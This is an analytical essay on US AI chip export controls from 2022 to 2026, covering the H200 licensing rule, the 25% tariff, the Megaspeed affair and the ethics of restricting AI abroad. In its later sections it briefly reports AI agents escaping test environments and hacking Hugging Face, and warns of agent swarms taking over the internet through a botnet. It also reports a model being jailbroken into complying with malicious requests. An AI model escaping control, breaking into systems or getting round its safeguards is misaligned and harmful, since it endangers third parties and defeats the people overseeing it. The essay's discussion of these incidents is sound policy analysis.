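Each aim would lead a government to write a different rule. If it worried only about military use, it would investigate the buyers and let a hospital chain buy as many chips as it wanted. If it wanted a lead over a rival country, it would limit the total number of chips going there, whoever bought them. If it feared AI itself, it would ask what models a buyer planned to train and how the buyer would test them, and presumably ask its own companies the same.

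The aims overlap. An army can take over a civilian company's chips, so limiting a country's total supply of chips also helps to keep computing power from its army. Some people want a lead for the sake of safety, because they think only a country that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind. But a rule's details can suggest which aim mattered most to the people who wrote it.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

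In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors.

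In April 2023 Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, said that the United States had not designed its security measures to gain a competitive advantage or hold back China's modernisation, though they might have economic effects.

Yellen and Sullivan could both have been sincere, since a government may want a lead in chips purely for military reasons. But export controls don't speed up American companies, so they can enlarge a lead only by slowing China down. If the government used controls to get the lead Sullivan described, it intended to slow China's chip industry as the means to that lead. Yellen's denial is more plausible as a claim about the government's motive for slowing China down.

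The official texts of the next two years fit this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave a military reason for tightening the controls in October 2023, saying it was restricting technologies that China could use to modernise its armed forces. In December 2024 the bureau described its intended effect on the chip industry, writing that some of its new measures were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain countries.

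### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country, and controlled exports of some models' weights. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run the model.

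According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" access to the best American models and to large clusters of chips. This rule came closer than any other American chip rule to making safety a condition of access, but still not very close, since its requirements for data-centre operators were largely about preventing theft and diversion.

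The rule never had any practical effect. Chip companies and some of America's allies objected to it, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Bureau did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The objections were mainly to worldwide licensing, so the repeal doesn't show that the new administration opposed the safety conditions in particular. But the administration did not carry those conditions over into the rules it wrote afterwards.

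### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until January 2026 the Bureau applied a presumption of denial to sales of advanced chips to China, so it normally refused applications. Then it agreed to consider applications for one class of chips case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the change to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in 2025 and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia.

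The Bureau defines the class by a chip's total processing performance and how fast it exchanges data with its memory. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips don't.

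In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security writes that American policy recognises the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", and that the change is necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The government was now justifying the sale of more chips by the same aim that Sullivan had set out just before the first controls.

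This is less contradictory than it sounds. Sullivan's successors could believe that China will depend on American chips if it is allowed to buy them, and will build its own if it isn't. But we learn little about a government's next step from hearing that it wants a lead. We also need to know how it thinks it can keep one, and American officials have changed their minds about that.

An exporter must certify that it meets nine conditions, several of which protect American customers. Sales to China may not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips. Nor may they use up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. (Nvidia designs the H200, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it.)

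The Bureau also caps exports of each product to China and Macau. Their total processing performance may not exceed half that of the units American customers have received since the product went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 may go to China and Macau.

The cap on H200s for China rises with American purchases, which is good evidence that it is meant to preserve a ratio between the two countries. If Americans buy another million H200s, China's allowance doubles, although each chip is as useful to the Chinese army as before. A government trying to limit a danger would be more likely to set a fixed number. The Bureau also says it intends the conditions to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's "capabilities or supply capacity".

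Other conditions are about who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its customers. The exporter must name any customers from China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will use the chips remotely. These conditions clearly serve the military aim, though they rely heavily on information from the buyer.

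### Does any condition concern the safety of the models?

None of the nine conditions requires anyone to report what models the buyer will train, test those models for dangerous abilities or show that the developer can control them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, but the test checks whether the chips are as slow as the exporter says.

The closest thing to a safety requirement is a condition on companies that rent out the chips. They need the Bureau's approval to share the weights of models trained on those chips with users not named in the application, and they may not give barred military users access to the models. This restricts who receives a model, but not how dangerous the model can be. A Chinese company with no military ties could meet every condition and train a model without any safety testing.

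There are innocent explanations for the omission. A chip seller can't easily find out what its customers will train two years later, and export officials aren't experts on AI safety. Officials who decide case by case could also consider a buyer's safety record, though the rule doesn't require applicants to supply it. But the Bureau had linked access to safety measures only a year earlier, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the possibility. The omission makes it less likely that reducing danger from AI itself was one of the rule's main aims.

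### The government's 25%

Trump had said that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds of these sales. The government collects the money through a tariff, which is a tax on imports, even though the chips are being exported to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how this works. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The importer pays the tariff when the chips enter the country, and the government does not refund it when they leave. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose a tariff.

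The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives a different reason for the tariff. It argues that the United States relies too much on foreign chip factories and that the tariff will encourage companies to build factories at home. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, consumer electronics, industry and government. In practice it applies to chips on their way to China, and taxing those gives companies little reason to build factories in the United States. The White House said that broader tariffs might follow, and those could encourage companies to build there.

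The tariff is one of the clearest cases in the record of a measure that doesn't match its stated reason, because an H200 is just as useful to an army after the seller has paid a quarter of its price to the US Treasury. The mismatch shows that the government wanted income from the sales, which gives it an interest in approving them, but not that the licence conditions are also a pretext.

The sums have been modest so far. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, so the government's share would be about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted the imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that in November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval,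 and that Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping them.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Since late 2023, American rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be used. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that others owned, and Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, owned a large number of them.

McGuire describes Megaspeed's rise in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Three weeks after the 2023 restriction, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean company, and four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers, had never run a data centre, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it secured Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers could ship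 the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it with Nvidia's chips.

The affair became public in November 2026, within a week of midterm elections in which the Democrats won Congress. Leaks revealed that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive and an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise Trump on technology, doubted the spying allegation. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board, but was chief executive again by early December.

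The Commerce Department's part in this is better evidence of the government's aims than the relationship is. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. The department also held up a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, although the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the company listed. It finally listed Megaspeed on 23 November, along with six other organisations in Southeast Asia. If the reports are accurate, a company's commercial interests delayed the enforcement of a rule that the government calls essential to national security.

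### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips they are not allowed to buy. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but the idea was older, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January.

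Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than those the leading developers use. The Bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban such arrangements outright.

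Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the dangers in more detail than the January rule did. (A presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, so the Bureau's use of the term isn't limited to superhuman systems.) The Bureau argues that with enough rented computing power, foreign companies could train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and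 sabotage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. A hostile government might do any of these things on purpose, and the list doesn't include a model escaping its developers' control.

Data centres don't need the new licence to run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer. The Bureau says that these systems do not pose the same security threat, and the exemption fits that reason well. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on recommender systems, so a government that mainly wanted to damage China's technology companies would have been unlikely to exempt them.

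The exemption for American companies in the five countries is harder to interpret. An American company is probably less likely than an unknown local firm to pass chips on to China, and American courts can punish it if it does. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their competitors in Singapore. Either security or commercial advantage would give a government reason to include it.

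Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The White House seems to have wanted a stricter rule than the Commerce Department would have written, since Treasury Secretary Bessent had also pressed for action against Megaspeed. This seems a more likely explanation for the Treasury's role than an economic aim.

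### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after more than eleven hours of closed questioning in the House. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (quoted in Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In written testimony, he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). McGuire complains that Huang didn't tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which they needed to know to judge the damage.

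The senators agreed that the controls mattered but described their purpose differently. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called AI a race that America must not lose. He said the race was not simply about market share but about "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She also wanted to rein in AI development at home, so she at least would restrain American companies to some degree too.

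Huang told the committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The January rule's guarantees for American customers and its 50% cap reflect much the same idea. This suggests that the government had settled on a version of leadership that the country's largest chip company could accept, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia shaped the rule.

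More restrictions may follow. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said in late November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, one of which would write into law, for at least 18 months, the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

### How large is the lead?

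Rhodium estimates the lead as a ratio, dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms. It considers two policies. Under the more permissive one, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licences, which would double the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. The results for 2030 also depend on how well China expands its own chip production:

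| Policy | Ratio in 2030 if China's production expands well | Ratio in 2030 if it expands poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent through American cloud companies | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 5 | 17 |

If production expands poorly, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 6% as much computing power as the United States has, instead of 20%. If it expands well, they would have 20% instead of 33%.

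These comparisons assume that the policy doesn't affect how fast China's production grows, but the two sides disagree about that. Huang and others argue that strict controls push China to make its own chips. If they are right, we should compare strict enforcement and good expansion with permissive rental and poor expansion, and the ratio is 5 in both cases. On those assumptions, the United States would give up its sales to China and be no further ahead in 2030, though it might be further ahead in the meantime.

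Huang's argument has some support in China. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes a telecoms analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. But the article appeared in the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, and the Chinese government would like Americans to believe that controls don't work. Another expert quoted in the article concedes that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time.

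*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining a few targeted restrictions with investment at home. A delay may be enough for some purposes, such as keeping a particular weapon out of use during a crisis, but it is much less satisfactory if the aim is dominance for generations.

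### The Chinese government's reading

China's government describes the controls as economic coercion. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the November rule by saying that the United States had overstretched the idea of national security, abused export controls and unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and added that the rule interfered with trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

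The Chinese government has an obvious interest in saying this, but parts of the charge don't depend on its sincerity. Guo also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its laws to people in other countries. The November rule plainly does this, whether or not it is justified. A Malaysian company that already owns its chips may need an American licence before it rents them to a Chinese customer.

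The complaint about national security also has some basis in American law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Bureau of Industry and Security its powers, states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. If security includes leadership in manufacturing, almost any successful foreign industry could count as a threat to it. The Bureau's mission statement also lists "economic objectives" alongside national security and foreign policy. These statements make Yellen's distinction between security and economic advantage difficult to apply, though they don't show that the chip rules have an economic purpose.

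Both ministries say that the November rule departs from what Trump and Xi had agreed. If advanced chips in Chinese hands are a grave danger, it is strange for the United States to offer them as part of a bargain. An American official could answer that governments often give up some security in one area to gain more in another, as they do when they negotiate over missiles. That is a fair answer if the United States received something that made it safer, but a 25% share of the proceeds is not a good example of that.

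The charge of suppression is weakest where China has restricted the same trade. Beijing held back the H200s in Hong Kong, so for much of 2026 it did as much as Washington to keep those chips out of China. China can reply that declining a product is different from being refused it, and that it declined because the United States had shown it might cut off supplies at any time.

### Western critics

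Some Western critics agree that the purpose is economic. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that American politicians use the vague language of national security to protect an economic order that the United States dominates. He quotes a 2025 congressional report that says the government has tried to sustain American leadership in chips and AI "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". He also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who called the controls the "best tool we have to outcompete China".

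These quotations are good evidence that politicians want a lead in AI. They don't show that politicians want it for profit, because a country can also want a lead out of fear of its rival's weapons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave both kinds of reason when he welcomed the November rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that the rule would keep chips out of ill-intentioned hands and help to protect "America's lead in the AI race". We can't tell from such a statement which reason would have been enough alone.

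The controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, one of the world's largest markets, but they also weaken Chinese competition for the American companies that develop AI models. Defenders of the controls can reasonably argue that a government that cared only about profits would be unlikely to block Nvidia's sales. The lost sales are evidence that the government isn't simply protecting Nvidia, but it may still be protecting other American companies.

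Other critics think the government has been too lenient. Scissors and Wong (2026) write in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want prosperity and victory in the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit. Warren was harsher, telling the hearing that Huang had put profit ahead of national security for years and had friends in the Trump administration who also stood to make a lot of money from selling to China.

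Wilkins and Warren both suspect that money influences the policy, but Wilkins thinks this explains why the rules are strict, while Warren thinks it explains why they are loose. Both could be partly right if different companies had influence at different times. But if critics can cite economic motives to explain whatever the government does, those motives don't help predict what it will do next. Warren's accusation is easier to check because it concerns particular decisions, such as the reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation. The Senate committee has asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to appear on 17 December, and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

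## How does restricting AI abroad differ from armed rescue?

A government that restricts chip sales has mixed motives, like an intervening state, and outsiders find it just as hard to tell how it ranks them. But withholding a product is very different from invading a country. Some of the differences make the government's motives matter less than an intervener's would, and others make them matter more.

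### Refusing to sell

Armed rescue involves killing people, which a company's refusal to sell usually doesn't. This difference matters because some of the best arguments for right intention depend on the killing. Tadros's argument, for instance, starts from people's right not to be killed. Nobody has a comparable right to buy a processor from Nvidia. If refusing to sell infringes no right, it seems to need no justification, whatever the reasons behind it.

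However, export controls stop companies such as Nvidia from making sales they want to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* points out that a government that sanctions another country legally restricts its own citizens, who may no longer trade with the target. The political philosopher Cécile Fabre holds that people have a presumptive right to trade with one another, even across borders. According to Christian Barry's review of her book *Economic Statecraft*, she allows governments to override that right to enforce human rights if the measure is necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective. AI controls therefore need a justification, though a weaker one than a war needs.

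A refusal can also be wrong because of its reason alone. A landlord may leave a flat empty without explaining why, but not to avoid having a black tenant. Likewise, officials who withheld chips because they despised Chinese people would act wrongly even if China had no claim to the chips.

But some refusals are duties. Barry argues that a state whose companies trade with a brutal regime can't claim to be a bystander, because the trade helps keep the regime going. He is writing about regimes that export natural resources, but the argument is more direct when the regime is buying the tools it will use to harm people. A gun dealer who knows that a customer is planning a murder must refuse to sell to him. If the dealer refuses only because the customer once insulted him, he has still done his duty. So the clearer it is that a buyer will use the chips to harm people, the less the seller's motive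 matters.

### Pressure and denial

Many sanctions work by making life in the target country worse until its government gives in. Critics object that states imposing such sanctions intend innocent people to suffer. *Harming to Help?* (Baumert 2018) describes Pattison's reply, from a book on the alternatives to war. Pattison argues that a state can act permissibly even if it intends some suffering, provided its motive, meaning its ultimate goal, is to reduce harm overall. He also thinks sanctions can spread the unavoidable harm more fairly than war, where it falls heavily on soldiers, or inaction, where a persecuted minority bears it.

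This makes motives far more important than they are in Pattison's account of armed intervention. When he discussed the book with a university class, some students worried that good motives might excuse terrible behaviour. He replied that the harm must still be proportionate, but Baumert says Pattison left the limits unclear.

AI controls mostly avoid the problem of intended harm because they work by denying the target something, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate mechanism from economic pressure. The controls could still keep chips from the Chinese army even if every Chinese hospital found another way to read its X-rays, so the hospitals' loss is a side effect. But a government that wants China's technology industry to fall behind needs Chinese companies to lose business, so it intends that harm. Two governments could issue the same rule and do the same damage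 while only one intends it, so the purpose of the controls matters if intended harm is harder to justify than a side effect.

Most sanctions also come with a demand, and the target can get them lifted by meeting it. The American chip rules set no conditions that China could meet to end them, so observers can't learn about the American government's aims by seeing whether it lifts the rules when China complies.

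### A forecast instead of a massacre

The worst harms that governments cite to justify AI controls have not happened yet, whereas in 1971 anyone could visit the refugee camps in India and ask people what they had fled from. Roth would allow an invasion only if mass killing is under way or imminent, and just war theorists have generally rejected wars against distant threats. A refusal to sell can be justified earlier, just as the gun dealer may turn a customer away weeks before the murder he is planning, when it would be far too early to shoot him.

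But a forecast is easier to distort than a body count. Suppose that a set of controls will cause 20,000 deaths by slowing medical progress in the target country, and that an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people. On average, the controls prevent more deaths than they cause if they reduce the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points, because 20,000 is 0.02% of 100 million. Nobody knows whether the real reduction would be ten times that or a tenth of it. A government that wants to weaken its rival will tend to believe the higher figure, as Bachman thinks the governments that wanted Qaddafi gone were too ready to believe he was massacring civilians.

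According to Fabre, a government that can't tell whether a sanction would be proportionate may wrongfully harm people if it imposes the sanction, and may wrongfully let others come to harm if it doesn't. She thinks that doing harm is worse, other things being equal, so a government in doubt should hold back unless the danger of inaction is much greater. Barry replies that a government that lets the trade continue may also be contributing to harm. If he is right, uncertainty doesn't clearly favour either selling or refusing to sell.

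The forecasts have become more specific since the United States imposed its first controls in 2022. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival American developer Anthropic, discusses the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower development. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

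That is a reason to restrain whoever builds such systems, but only an indirect reason to restrain China, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. When a danger is this uncertain, we have to rely more on the judgement of the people who warn us about it, so their motives matter more.

### Rescue or self-defence?

A humanitarian intervention protects foreigners, but AI controls are supposed to protect Americans too, since Americans would be among the victims of a Chinese cyberattack or of an AI system that nobody could control. Self-defence is therefore often a better model for AI controls than rescue. Motive matters less to the extent that the controls are self-defence, because a country defending itself is expected to care about its own safety, and that interest can't be an ulterior motive. Under the United Nations Panel's "proper purpose" test, averting a threat to oneself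 is also a proper purpose.

This covers only an interest in safety, though, not one in profit or prestige. The two are hard to tell apart when a state is protecting itself, because its wish to be secure looks very much like its wish to be powerful. India's interest in breaking up Pakistan, by contrast, was plainly different from the Bengalis' interest in staying alive.

The comparison also has a legal limit. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and building a capable AI model isn't one. AI controls are closer to a precaution, but unlike a precaution that affects only the country taking it, they need a justification because they restrict what people in other countries can build.

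### People who did not ask for help

Many Bengalis wanted India to intervene, but the Chinese public has not asked the United States to limit its access to AI and stands to lose a lot from such limits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delaying AI in China could lead to many deaths there, although Chinese patients could still benefit from cures discovered elsewhere.

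*Economic Statecraft* (Hecht 2020), another review of Fabre's book, gives Fabre's reasons for thinking that a government may make people bear such costs. People who contribute to human rights violations have no right to the trade that helps them do it. Others can be made to bear some of the costs because they owe the victims help or reparation. Even people who owe nothing may have to bear costs if every alternative is worse.

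On this account, a Chinese company that supplies facial recognition to the police in Xinjiang has no right to the chips, but a start-up that designs proteins has done nothing to lose its right. The start-up's owners may have a duty to help protect people from dangerous AI, but Fabre thinks such duties require only moderate sacrifices. If the controls would ruin the company, the government has to argue that this is the lesser evil, and that argument again depends on the uncertain forecast. Fabre generally prefers narrow sanctions against people known to contribute significantly to abuses, and a limit on a whole country's supply of chips is much broader.

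Defenders of the controls distinguish the Chinese people from the Communist Party. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, says the company's concern is with the Party, which uses AI to censor speech and enforce harsh policies on ethnic minorities. A Uyghur living under constant surveillance might well welcome anything that made surveillance more expensive. But the controls don't free anyone, and Anthropic also wants democracies to stay ahead in adopting AI at home and supplying it to the rest of the world. It is less clear why the Chinese public should accept those aims.

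Grynaviski judges right intention by whether the people affected could endorse the intervener's motives. Chinese citizens could endorse a wish to prevent an AI system from escaping human control, since it would endanger them too, but they could hardly endorse a wish for generations of American dominance. Grynaviski had in mind the people an intervention is meant to help, and the Chinese public is only partly in that position. But if nobody has asked for their consent, it matters more whether they could reasonably give it, and that depends on what the controls are for.

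### Building what one restricts

The United States restricts AI development in China while American companies build the most capable AI systems in the world, whereas India was not committing massacres while it fought to stop one. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then about China in particular. They went on to help American companies pursue AI that could match people at most kinds of work, while trying to slow China down.

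Fabre ends her book with a chapter on double standards, and Hecht reports her view that a state with a poor record may sometimes still be in a position to condemn and sanction others. This seems right. If a drunk man takes another drunk's car keys, he prevents an accident, and he shouldn't have to give them back. But if he then drives himself home, we will doubt that he took the keys to keep the road safe.

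The American double standard should cause more or less doubt depending on which danger the controls are meant to reduce. If the danger is that the Chinese government will use AI for repression, American officials can argue that their own companies aren't creating the same danger. If the danger is that developers will lose control of AI, American companies are creating it too, and with far more computing power.

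Officials could reply that American companies are more careful. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. These figures show how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developer can keep control of it. The American record on control is not reassuring. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents.

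### The lead as a means to safety

The usual sign that a rescue is a pretext is that the government gains something the rescue didn't require, such as a province or an oilfield. Some defenders of AI controls argue that the government's gain, a lead in AI, is itself what makes people safe. Amodei explained the argument most fully in a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk. He said that if American and Chinese companies are level, neither side can slow down without falling behind, so neither will take enough care. But if the United States has a two-year lead, it might use six months of it to make its systems safe and still be ahead.

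A country can extend its lead in AI by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety, so Amodei favours export controls, which increase the lead without making American companies rush.

The effect of a delay depends on the size of the lead. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argued that stricter policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-month delay would use up a six-month lead but leave 18 months of a 24-month lead.

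In September 2026, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation to slow development, including speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His second reason for wanting a lead is that he thinks an authoritarian government with the best AI could dominate democracies militarily.

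These two reasons conflict once the United States is ahead. A government that slows down to work on safety gives up some of the lead that protects it from domination. It can always say that it would like to slow down but needs to keep its remaining lead, and outsiders would find it very hard to show that this was an excuse.

The size of the lead that safety requires is also in doubt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could copy would be less capable and there would be fewer secrets to steal. If each month of American delay held China back by a third of a month, a six-month delay would shrink the lead by only four months.

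Parrack thinks the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, not a lead of a few months. By his estimate, a leading American company's extra computing power might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese competitor with equally capable AI. It could then work at little more than half speed without the competitor gaining on it. This is an argument for keeping the controls that protect the advantage in computing power, but also for starting to slow down now. A government that says it needs a larger lead before it can be careful should explain why the present one isn't enough.

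### When gain is the intention and protection the motive

In an armed rescue, the intention is to protect people, and the motive is suspect. Amodei's argument reverses this. A government that follows it intends to slow China and stay ahead, and its motive is the safety that this lead is supposed to bring.

Chip restrictions pose a problem for the view that only intention matters. Two governments might issue identical chip rules, one to gain time to make AI safe and the other to dominate the world economy. Both intend to slow China down. By Tesón's test, a goal is merely a motive if the act can succeed without achieving it. A chip restriction can slow China even if nobody uses the extra time for safety, so safety is only a motive. If motives are irrelevant, we have to judge the two governments' rules alike, and the protective aim that was meant to justify the restriction makes no difference.

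One way to avoid this is to count a definite plan as part of the intention. Someone saving for an operation has chosen a surgeon and asked about the price, while a miser who only talks about an operation has done neither. A government that means to spend its lead on safety should have decided when it will slow down, who will check that companies comply, and what the companies must do with the time. Amodei has outlined such a plan, but that doesn't show that the government has adopted it. He credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with encouraging outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. These steps are useful, but neither requires the United States to give up any of its lead.

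We can also use Kamm's method of asking what an agent would do if it could have one result without the other. Suppose China offered to accept inspections and slow its AI development along with the United States, on condition that both countries ended up level. A government that wanted the lead only for safety would consider the offer seriously, though it might reasonably worry about cheating. One that wanted the lead for its own sake would refuse even if the inspections were reliable.

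Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat can produce a deal only if the government is willing to drop it in return. If Salib is right, Amodei's combination of cooperation and unyielding export controls may not be possible, and the United States would have to choose between keeping its lead and reaching an agreement.

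### Karpf's objection

Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that morality and self-interest coincide so neatly. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them as soon as they got in its way. As evidence, Karpf points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

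Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Both accounts could be true, since a company can make real sacrifices and still refuse any that would make it lose first place. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei has an interest in them. That doesn't refute his argument, because two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities may be under pressure to cut corners regardless of who says so.

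Karpf is writing about a company, but the objection is more worrying when applied to a government. A government could restrict chips partly out of sincere concern for safety and still put its lead first whenever the two conflicted. It would then fail the main-purpose test on the practical reading, which requires protection to take priority when aims conflict. And because the lead makes people safer only if someone eventually gives up part of it for safety, the government would impose the burdens of the controls on China without ever delivering the benefit that was supposed to justify them.

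### Threats to sabotage or strike AI projects

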